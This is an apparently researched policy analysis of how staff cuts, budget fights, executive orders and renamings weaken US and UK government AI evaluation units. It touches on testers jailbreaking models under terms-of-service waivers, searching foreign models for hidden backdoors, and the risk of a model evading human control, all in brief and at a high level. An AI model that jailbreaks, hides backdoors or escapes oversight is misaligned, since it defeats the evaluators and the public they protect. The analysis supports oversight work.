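# Political fragility of AI evaluation capacity inside government agencies

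## What government AI evaluators do and what they depend on

Several governments employ small teams of engineers and scientists who test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The United Kingdom and the United States each created such a team in late 2023. Neither is a regulator, and both rely on companies to give them access to models, ideally before release. Both are also part of government departments, where an election, a budget or a senior official's decision can weaken them.

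The American team is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration launched it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September directing federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). "The US institute" here refers to the unit under any of these names. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

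### One evaluation from start to finish

Before releasing its model o1 on 5 December 2024, OpenAI let staff from the US institute and UK AISI test a version of it for a limited period. NIST published an overview of the joint test and a long technical report, so outsiders can follow most of what happened.

Evaluators need access to models, and that access can be shallow or deep. An ordinary customer sends a model questions and reads the answers, but the US institute's agreements with developers go further. Slides from NIST (2026) list privileged access before and after release, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" a model, meaning trick it into breaking its own rules. Developers often also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers need these because when a model refuses a question about pathogens, they learn little about how much it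 could help someone who got past the refusal. In another collaboration, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. The US institute needs no permission to evaluate open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 it evaluated two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Evaluators next choose which risks to test for. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) chose biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the thinking behind such choices as risk modelling. Evaluators write out a path from an ability, such as writing certain kinds of code, to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and design tests for the steps along it. Detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information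 about the path and who might follow it.

Then the evaluators run the tests. The cheapest are automated question sets, where a second model grades the answers using a rubric from human experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also probe the model by hand. The most expensive tests are uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

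UK AISI sorted these methods into tiers in 2024. Light automated testing took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. Worrying results led to one to two weeks of more manual work and, if that also produced worrying results, several weeks of intensive expert testing. Testing a model through all three tiers could therefore take more than a month. The voluntary federal framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for up to 30 days of access.

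At every tier, evaluators have to draw out the model's best performance by rewording prompts, attaching tools or training it further. If they do this poorly, a dangerous model can look harmless. UK AISI admitted in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. So when a team loses its best people, it may run as many tests as before but get less reliable results, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

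The last step is reporting. The two institutes tested o1 separately, compared methods and interpretations, and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Within the US government, findings can circulate through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the US institute chairs. According to NIST, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The public received the overview and the technical report. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's own safety document, mentions the government tests in one sentence and omits their results, so public access to those results depended on the institutes being free to publish them.

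### The inputs, and who can take them away

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation infrastructure" for the resources behind a test: computing power, access to models, test data, tools, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep all of these available over time. It argues that taking part in an evaluation is different from controlling it, and asks whether the provider of each resource can withdraw it at will. The same question is useful for government units. The answers below are for the US institute.

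| Input | What it is for | Who can remove it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Designing tests, drawing out a model's abilities, interpreting results | The administration: within days for a director or a recent hire, more slowly for others |
| Money | Salaries, contractors, equipment | Congress, usually through a yearly appropriation |
| Computing power | Running large batches of automated and agent tests | Largely whoever controls the money |
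| Classified knowledge | Judging nuclear risk and some other weapons and cyber risks | The agencies that hold it, by ceasing to share |
| Model access | Every test except those on open-weight models | The developer, at any time; the government too, by ending an agreement |
| Mandate | Authority to approach companies and coordinate agencies | The president or the Commerce Secretary, by a new directive, while no statute fixes it |
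| Freedom to report | Informing the public and letting others check the work | Officials above the institute, by a single instruction |

An administration can therefore remove evaluators' people, mandate and freedom to report more quickly than the other things they depend on, because it doesn't need a vote in Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the US institute, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials out of Commerce. Ordinary staff had looked just as vulnerable in February 2025, when most were still on probation and so easier to dismiss, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump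 administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

Agencies can lose such people faster than they can replace them. In a December 2025 recruiting notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST sought AI research engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational biologists, and researchers who know how to validate measurements of AI systems in real settings. Few people have those skills, and they are hard to recruit to a unit that has just been through a round of dismissals.

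Funding changes more slowly, but the budget is small enough that even a modest cut would hurt. Transformer put the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, of which $10 million came from appropriations. The remaining third was one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years.

Model access is the one thing on the list that the government mostly does not control. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not let UK AISI test new models, even though no British minister had made any cuts. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

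### Why governments test models themselves

Developers test their own models, and nonprofits and contractors test them too. The arguments for a government team concern secrets, incentives and accountability, and each has a weakness.

The argument that evaluators need classified information is strongest for nuclear weapons. OpenAI used none when it tested o1 for nuclear and radiological risk, and it acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. But Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* against overestimating the need for security clearances. Much of the work of building biological tests requires no clearance, because a test can measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods without using secret material.

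NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists leading *unclassified* evaluations among the US institute's duties. The June 2026 order assigned the building of a classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with NIST in a consulting role, and let the NSA's director determine which models the framework covers. The advantage of secret knowledge therefore belongs to the government as a whole, and the institute depends on other agencies for access to it, through TRAINS and through agreements that allow testing in classified settings.

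A developer that evaluates its own model benefits from a good result. Outside evaluators have a milder conflict of interest if they need the developer's business next year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions close relationships with the developer's staff as another reason they might soften findings. A civil servant on a fixed salary has no such commercial stake.

Civil servants can, however, have political conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and political or ideological ones as harder to identify and contain. The US institute's duties give some reason to take political conflicts seriously. It measures the dangers of American models, serves as industry's main point of contact in government, and represents the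 United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. An official could do all of this honestly, but the combination is awkward for anyone who has to report unfavorable findings about an American product.

The argument from accountability has the most precedent. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, where checking a company's claims was costly, and where the risks were uncertain and likely to fall on outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body oversees the auditors. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical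 model tests, especially those that need some access to a model's inner workings, and leave many other audits to a supervised private market. They think large jurisdictions such as the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff.

Their study describes how regimes divide the work but does not measure which division works best. It is decent evidence that governments tend to step in under conditions like those of advanced AI, but weaker evidence that they do the job well. Accountability also has a serious drawback here, because testers who answer to elected officials have to take instructions from them, including instructions to stop testing.

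### What the testing agreements require

The US institute gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the first two agreements continued under updated memoranda, after being renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

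A company agrees to share a model, the institute tests it, and the two exchange results in confidence. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements". Its public summaries of the agreements mention no right for the institute to publish its findings, and no duty for the company to fix a problem or delay a release. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to the institute. The June 2026 order did not change that, since it states that its framework must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

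The government can compel AI companies to act, but it can do so without relying on the testers' work. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The institute appears to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

The agreements are still useful. A developer that hears about a flaw before release has its own reasons to fix it, and officials learn about upcoming models. But the agreements work only while both sides remain willing to cooperate.

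### Closed, shrunken or silenced

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by three conditions: evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings, they have the practical means to run and repeat tests, and their institution lasts long enough to continue the work. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, a team may publish freely but have precarious funding, or have excellent equipment but no permission to speak. A government unit can therefore lose its independence by losing any one of the three.

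Closure is the easiest to recognise. The staff leave, the agreements lose their government party, and developers have no government evaluator to send models to.

A unit that shrinks keeps its name and mandate but has fewer people or less money. It may stop evaluating whole areas of risk, or run only the quick automated tests, which UK AISI cautioned cannot support strong claims by themselves. The damage builds gradually, and the unit can still publish reports that look much like its old ones.

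In the remaining case, the unit survives, perhaps with its staff and budget intact, but loses its independence because officials above it decide what it may publish and whether its findings reach anyone with power. The US institute came close to this in 2026. In May it had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. In June, Transformer reported, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Counting staff or completed tests would not reveal this kind of loss, and more funding would not reverse it.

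## Staff cuts and budget threats

An administration can shrink an evaluation unit without closing it by dismissing staff, leaving vacancies unfilled, or asking Congress for less money. The second Trump administration did all three to NIST in 2025, and that February many observers expected NIST's US AI Safety Institute to be among the units cut. The institute kept its appropriation, and there is no good evidence that it lost technical staff to dismissals. The losses it did suffer came more slowly, and most are hard to count.

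### Why a cut aimed at recent hires hits a new unit

New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one year and sometimes two, during which an agency can dismiss them with little procedure. To lay off established staff, an agency normally has to carry out a formal "reduction in force", with notice periods and rules about who goes first. An administration that wants to shrink the workforce quickly will therefore start with the people on probation, whatever they work on.

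Dismissing probationary staff does more damage to an office that hired recently. A laboratory that replaces 5% of its staff each year has about 5% on probation at any time, while a unit that did nearly all its hiring in the past year has nearly everyone on probation. The institute was close to the second case in February 2025, when it was little more than a year old. GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* noted that its youth could make it especially vulnerable to an across-the-board cut. Someone with ten years at an AI company was as easy to dismiss as a new graduate who had joined the government in the same month.

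A cut of this kind also tends to remove people with skills that the government has only just started to recruit. The Biden administration had run a recruitment drive for AI experts. Lawfare reported that the White House counted 250 of them in post by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025. Many of these recruits would still have been on probation when the cuts began.

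### 497 dismissals forecast, 73 carried out

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS offices, which hand out federal money for semiconductor manufacturing and research. The plan would have removed about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and a much larger share of the staff at its AI Safety Institute. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the AI Safety Institute was "gutted".

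Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) covered the same plan more cautiously. It reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but some of its sources said the administration had not yet made a final decision on how many to dismiss. Fortune (2025) was less cautious, writing the next day that the institute was "effectively done for". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the plans an alarming threat in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), but added "if confirmed".

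The dismissals came on Monday 3 March and were far fewer. Axios (2025) counted 73, of whom 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and reported that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave a similar total but quoted a dismissed employee who said that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. That claim is hard to reconcile with a count of 42 unless the offices were already very small, so the Axios figure is probably more reliable.

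The actual cut was about 15% of the forecast. It still fell mainly on new offices, since the CHIPS programme had also hired recently. Those who worried about probationary staff were right that recent hires would be vulnerable, but they did not foresee an exemption for technical staff. The exemption meant that the cut took account of what people worked on, and it spared the institute's testers.

It is unclear why the administration held back. In early March, AIP (2025), the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, noted that House Democrats had written to the Commerce Department about the reported layoffs. A federal court in California had ruled that the government's personnel office lacked the authority to order agencies to fire people, but the ruling named other agencies, and NIST went ahead with its firings. Elsewhere in government, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had begun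 to call back dismissed workers after discovering that their work was critical. Any of these could have had an effect. If public alarm helped reduce the number of firings, the forecast partly prevented what it predicted, and the episode is only weak evidence that such warnings are overblown.

The courts gave dismissed staff little protection. In mid-March 2025, judges in California and Maryland ordered several agencies to offer dismissed probationary staff their jobs back, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). But Zhang (2026) reports in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that science agencies fired and rehired some people more than once and put others on leave for months, in a few cases until December. A court eventually found the firings illegal but did not require agencies to take many of the workers back. An AI testing team that lost its staff for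 nine months would be without them for several model releases, even if a judge later ruled in their favor.

### The slower loss

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, before NIST dismissed anyone. The administration also left the institute's staff out of the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris. People with other job offers could see these as early signs that the unit had lost standing.

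More than 700 people left NIST during 2025, by Zhang's count from federal personnel data, and the agency ended the year 17% smaller. Only about 80 used the deferred resignation programme, which paid people their full salary for several months if they agreed to quit. The data show no completed reductions in force at NIST. Even if all 73 March dismissals stood, roughly 550 people must have left in other ways, presumably ordinary resignations, retirements and expired appointments.

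Some of those people would have left in any year, but NIST would normally have replaced them. In 2025 it mostly couldn't, because the administration froze federal hiring that January. A year later the freeze was still in force with no end date. None of the science agencies Zhang examined hired new employees equal to more than 2% of its workforce in 2025. AIP reported that the White House also told agencies to plan for no more than one hire for every four departures.

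A hiring freeze shrinks a unit that relies on short stays much faster than an office of career metrologists. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has described the institute's staffing model as "tours of duty", in which skilled people come from industry and later go back. If the average tour lasts two years, about half the team leaves each year, so a complete one-year freeze would cut the unit roughly in half without any dismissals.

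The freeze on the institute cannot have been complete, because by December 2025 it was advertising for experts. NIST said they could join through ordinary federal hiring or as guest researchers. Guest researchers can keep a project going, but a team made up of them depends on their employers continuing to lend them.

### How many people work there

NIST's budget documents give figures for all of its AI work but no separate headcount for the institute, which is one part of that work. Journalists have supplied a few comparisons. The fiscal-year figures below come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. A "full-time equivalent" is one person's full-time work for a year.

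| Date | Best available figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | No count; most staff on probation | The institute |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 81 posts, 67 full-time equivalents | All NIST work on AI |
| Fiscal year 2026 | 93 posts, 82 full-time equivalents (planned) | All NIST work on AI |
| July 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff | The institute |
| Fiscal year 2027 request | 34 extra posts, 25 full-time equivalents in the first year | The institute |

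The institute had at most roughly 67 federal staff in 2025, and probably far fewer, because it accounted for only about a fifth of NIST's AI spending. The figure of 67 may itself be inexact, because full-time equivalents come to about 83% of posts in most of NIST's research programmes, which looks more like the result of a formula than a count of people.

Between 2025 and 2026, the number of posts in NIST's laboratory programmes fell from 2,675 to 2,450. AI was the only programme to gain posts, which shows that it was a priority for NIST. The increase doesn't fit with deep cuts to the institute, but these numbers can't show whether the institute shrank in 2025. The extra posts could be elsewhere in NIST's AI work, and a listed post may be vacant.

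### One budget year from request to spending

The American fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes NIST's budget process, which starts well over a year before the fiscal year begins. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the secretary's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The president then sends a combined request to Congress. The administration can therefore drop or expand an item before Congress sees it.

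House and Senate committees each write their own spending bill, and the two chambers negotiate a common text for the president to sign. For fiscal year 2026, House Republicans released a bill in July 2025 that was gentler on science than the president's request, but the Senate committee's version had stalled the week before in a dispute over the FBI's headquarters, Axios (2025) reported. No appropriation was in place when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and the government shut down for 43 days. On 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, President Trump signed the law that funds the Commerce Department, according to *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026).

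Even a signed appropriations law does not settle how much the institute gets. The law sets totals for large accounts, and an explanatory statement from the negotiators gives more detailed directions. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 statement directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the institute. Because the institute's share has no minimum, NIST could give it $6 million, spend the rest on other AI research, and still follow the wording. Agencies usually follow such statements closely because the same committees will write next year's bill, but this constraint is more political than legal.

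The executive then reviews NIST's spending plan, a step that Gates and Szakal include in their timeline for 2026. This review could easily delay spending. If the money arrives in late January and the review takes two months, only half the fiscal year remains to hire people and sign contracts.

Finally, NIST has to commit the money, and in 2025 it committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million that Congress provided for AI, or about 75%. Its laboratories as a whole committed an amount equal to 98% of their appropriation. The $12.8 million gap in AI spending was larger than the institute's entire yearly appropriation. NIST didn't lose the money, since it planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in 2026 against $56.0 million of new funding, but the work it was meant to fund happened later or not at all. The budget submission doesn't explain the gap or show how much of it belonged to the institute.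 A hiring freeze is a likely cause, because it would leave money budgeted for new staff unspent.

The same discretion can protect a unit. Congress cut NIST's laboratory funding by $13.25 million for 2026. Gates and Szakal wrote in an earlier edition of their update that NIST would protect the administration's priorities, including AI and cybersecurity, and spread the cut over everything else.

### The figures for 2025 to 2027

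The table compares the president's budget requests with what Congress did. Most of the NIST figures are from Gates and Szakal. "Local projects" are grants to outside institutions that members of Congress choose. They pass through NIST's accounts and make its total look much larger, but they don't fund NIST's own research. A dash means no separate figure is available.

| Fiscal year and stage | NIST total | NIST laboratories | The institute |
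|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $1,157.0m | $857.2m | $10m |
| 2026, president's request | $831.9m | $707.2m | – |
| 2026, House subcommittee | About $1,280m | – | – |
| 2026, enacted | $1,847.1m ($1,183.9m without local projects) | $843.9m | Up to $10m |
| 2027, president's request | $854.0m | $729.2m | $27m to $28m |
| 2027, House committee | $1,299.8m ($1,025.2m without local projects) | $725.4m | – |
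| 2027, Senate committee | $1.1bn | – | – |
| 2027, enacted | Not yet; stopgap at 2026 levels | Not yet | Not yet |

The 2026 budget request would have cut NIST's funding by $325 million, or 28%, but Congress rejected the cut. A House subcommittee instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The final law gave NIST slightly more than in 2025, even excluding local projects, though funding for its laboratories fell 1.5%. CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

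The 2027 budget request would cut NIST's laboratories by $114.7 million and end federal funding for a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers, while raising the AI budget by $17.0 million. Laboratory programmes other than AI would together lose about 17% of their funding. NIST assigns the AI increase to the institute, whose new total would be $27 million according to the budget submission and $28 million according to slides by Gates and Szakal. The difference seems to come from whether the increase includes $0.9 million for inflation.

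About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and another $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST would measure success by the number of evaluation reports the institute publishes, with a target of eight in 2027 instead of four, rising to 12 by 2029. NIST presented this plan in June 2026, the same month the administration stopped the institute from publishing, so an administration can evidently request more money for a unit while restricting its work.

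### The modernization fund loan

For a while the institute had a second source of money. In July 2024 the General Services Administration, which manages property and technology for other agencies, announced that the Commerce Department would receive a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund to support the institute's growth (GSA, 2024). Transformer counts half of this loan in its $15 million total for the institute in 2026.

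That total may be too high. NIST's budget submission records a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for technology modernization in fiscal year 2025 and none in 2026. The institute could have been spending money that arrived earlier, or NIST could have recorded the money in another account. The safe figure for 2026 is the $10 million from Congress, which NIST's documents round up to a base of $11 million.

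Either way, the fund was a poor substitute for an appropriation. When the award came through, Representative Haley Stevens told FedScoop that she welcomed one-time money but that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Representative Jay Obernolte had requested another $10 million for the institute in the previous budget round but had not received it. If Transformer's figures are right, the end of the loan would reduce the institute's funding by a third without Congress voting for a cut.

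### Where the 2027 bill stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its bill until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields the money should support, but has no line for the institute.

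Congress passed a stopgap funding measure, called a continuing resolution, a month early because both parties wanted to avoid another long shutdown. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Continuing resolutions generally fund agencies at the previous year's level, and this one expires on 11 December 2026.

A second stopgap looks likely. Senator Mike Rounds, who is on the Appropriations Committee, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the regular bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had reportedly suggested an extension to 31 March, and some Democrats preferred February. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine a stopgap with the annual defense bill (Rosenberg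 and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The hard questions in those talks concerned Iran and military spending, and the institute, whose money depends on the outcome, plays no part in them.

A stopgap until the end of March would keep the institute at its old funding rate for half of fiscal year 2027. The 34 new posts would have to wait, even though the president has asked for them and no one in Congress seems to object. A unit with support in both parties and the White House can still go without an increase, because Congress finds it easier to extend last year's budget than to agree on a new one.

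### What the 2025 shutdown did

During a lapse in funding, an agency sends home most staff whose work the law does not treat as essential. It is unclear whether any of the institute's testers kept working through the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, or how many evaluations they postponed. A shutdown that long could use up the whole 30-day testing window in the June 2026 order.

The Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services departments also issued about 1,300 layoff notices in total during the shutdown, Zhang reports. Courts temporarily blocked the layoffs, and a stopgap funding law later barred them until 13 February 2026. The personnel data record no such layoffs at NIST, and Zhang doesn't say whether anyone there received a notice. Even so, people across the Commerce Department spent part of that winter unsure whether they would have jobs in the spring.

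### Did the threats do the damage?

There is a fairly strong case that budget threats are not the main cause. Congress rejected the deep cut proposed for 2026, and the institute's appropriation never fell. The institute kept testing models and signed agreements with three more developers. For 2027, the administration itself wants to more than double the institute's funding. The harm is hard to see from these facts alone.

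NIST lost 17% of its workforce in a year when its appropriation barely changed, so an agency can lose staff even when Congress protects its budget. These departures are the best-measured damage of the period, and they came mainly from the hiring freeze and individual decisions to leave rather than from the appropriations process. It is unknown how many of the 700 people who left worked at the institute.

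Fear probably caused some of those decisions to leave. NIST staff spent almost two weeks in early 2025 waiting to hear who would lose their job, and technical staff could easily find better-paid work. Axios observed at the time that better pay elsewhere might also discourage dismissed science and technology workers from returning to government. But nobody has surveyed the people who left the institute, and some of them would have gone to an AI company even without the threats.

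The evidence on lost recruits is weaker still, because there is no list of people who never applied. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that it is hard to bring testing experts into government, and he attributed this to pay. NIST's figures support that explanation. Its 2027 request budgets $143,913 a year for an AI research scientist at one grade and $169,279 at the next, less than private companies would pay. Kratsios didn't mention job security, but an official of the administration that ordered the cuts had little reason to, so his silence is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Pay and job security probably both matter, since a candidate considering a large pay cut will want to know that the job will still exist in a year.

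Flat funding is the best-documented harm, and it began before the threats did. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for 2024, in a budget that cut NIST's overall funding by nearly 12%, and declined Stevens and Obernolte's request for more. It provided the same amount for 2025 and 2026. Meanwhile, the number of developers with agreements more than doubled, and the models became far more capable, so each needed more difficult tests. UK AISI's budget is almost six times as large. Obernolte now thinks the institute will need close to $100 million a year, but the House bill to write the institute into law would allow only $20 million.

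The threatened cuts may have contributed to the stagnation. When the president asks for a 28% cut to an agency, its supporters in Congress focus on restoring the old level, and a flat budget for one small unit can look like a success. This is speculation, and the flat first year shows that Congress could hold the budget flat without such a threat. But it would explain how proposed cuts that mostly failed could still leave the institute about where it started.

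### How cuts to NIST reach a protected unit

The institute is a small part of NIST and uses the agency's central offices for human resources, purchasing, information systems and facilities. A new tester cannot start until human resources has processed the appointment, and a contract for computing power has to go through purchasing. Zhang found that the heaviest staff losses across the science agencies in 2025 were in administration and in program management and analysis. If NIST followed that pattern, the institute could wait months longer to hire someone even if its own budget were not cut.

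Budget cuts could also weaken the scientific support available to the institute. To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the institute needs people who know laboratory biology, and NIST employs such people in other programmes. The 2027 request would cut biotechnology by 35% and cybersecurity by 5%. On paper, neither programme would lose any posts, because the cuts fall on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment. But a biologist without a laboratory budget would be less able to help a colleague check a model's advice in the laboratory. The budget documents don't make clear how much the institute relies on these programmes, so the size of this effect is a guess.

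Congress may not protect NIST's laboratory programmes from cuts. The House committee's total for NIST is much higher than the president's because it rejected his request to end the manufacturing programme and added $274.6 million for local projects. For the laboratories, it proposed $725.4 million, slightly less than the president had requested. If that figure becomes law and NIST still gives the institute its $17 million, NIST will have to take the money from other laboratory programmes.

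## Executive orders, statutes and how long agencies last

Congress sets the institute's budget, but no law requires the Commerce Department to have an institute. The department created it under its general powers. A commerce secretary can therefore rename it, change its duties, replace its head, merge it into another office or close it without a vote in Congress. The closest thing to a legal requirement is section 22A of the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, which since 2021 has required NIST as a whole to support research and voluntary standards for AI. NIST could do that without testing any frontier models.

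Several bills would codify the institute, meaning they would write it into statute. Codification would probably have prevented less of what happened in 2025 and 2026 than its supporters hope, mainly because the administration never tried to close the institute.

### What the revocation of Order 14110 removed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can withdraw an executive order at any time with a signature.

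The institute survived because the order had not created it. The order gave NIST new work, including writing guidelines for attacking a model to find its flaws. Two days later, the Biden administration announced the institute, which was to do much of that work. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't depend on the order either.

The revocation did end a reporting requirement. Order 14110 had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump took office. After the revocation, the institute had to rely on what companies agreed to share.

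Three days later, Trump signed a second order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The institute's future remained undecided until June.

### New names and old duties

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The duties listed in the statement broke much less with the past than this remark did.

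The institute kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its role as industry's "primary point of contact" also came from the previous administration, which used nearly the same phrase in an October 2024 national security memorandum. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

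The institute's priorities did change. Its strategic vision of May 2024 covered risks to public safety, individual rights and national security, but the 2025 list named only national security. The list limited the focus to "demonstrable risks", which could discourage work on dangers that no one has yet observed, such as a model evading human control. It also added the assessment of foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors. The institute's international role almost reversed. In November 2024 it had hosted the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes, and now it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

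The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute more to do. It assigned the institute to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and help other agencies run their own evaluations. The plan also named it as a partner in a Defense Department research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and told agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers. Although the plan came with no money and had no more legal permanence than an executive order, it was a strong endorsement of a unit that many had expected to disappear in February.

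The renaming of autumn 2026 changed even less. Hendrix recounts that Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made this federal policy a week later. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's web page about its AI work, shows an edit dated the following day. The six duties that NIST now lists for CAISSI match those of June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory now say "NIST staff".

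The institute's names are therefore a poor guide to what it does. Its work narrowed in 2025. In 2026 its work officially stayed the same, but it lost most of its independence.

### How often agencies end

For a while, political scientists thought government bodies lasted almost forever. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organizations that existed within the executive branch in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed in 1973. He put their yearly death rate at roughly half the failure rate of private businesses.

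This method has a large gap because it compares two dates fifty years apart. Kaufman missed every organization that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, and those are the short-lived ones. The survivors from 1923 had also passed their riskiest years before he started counting.

David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), avoided the problem by following federal agencies from their creation. He estimated the risk that an agency created between 1946 and 1997 would end in a given year, provided it had lasted that long. He found that 62% had ended by 1997 and that political turnover was a main cause. Agencies were at greater risk once their opponents had replaced the politicians who set them up.

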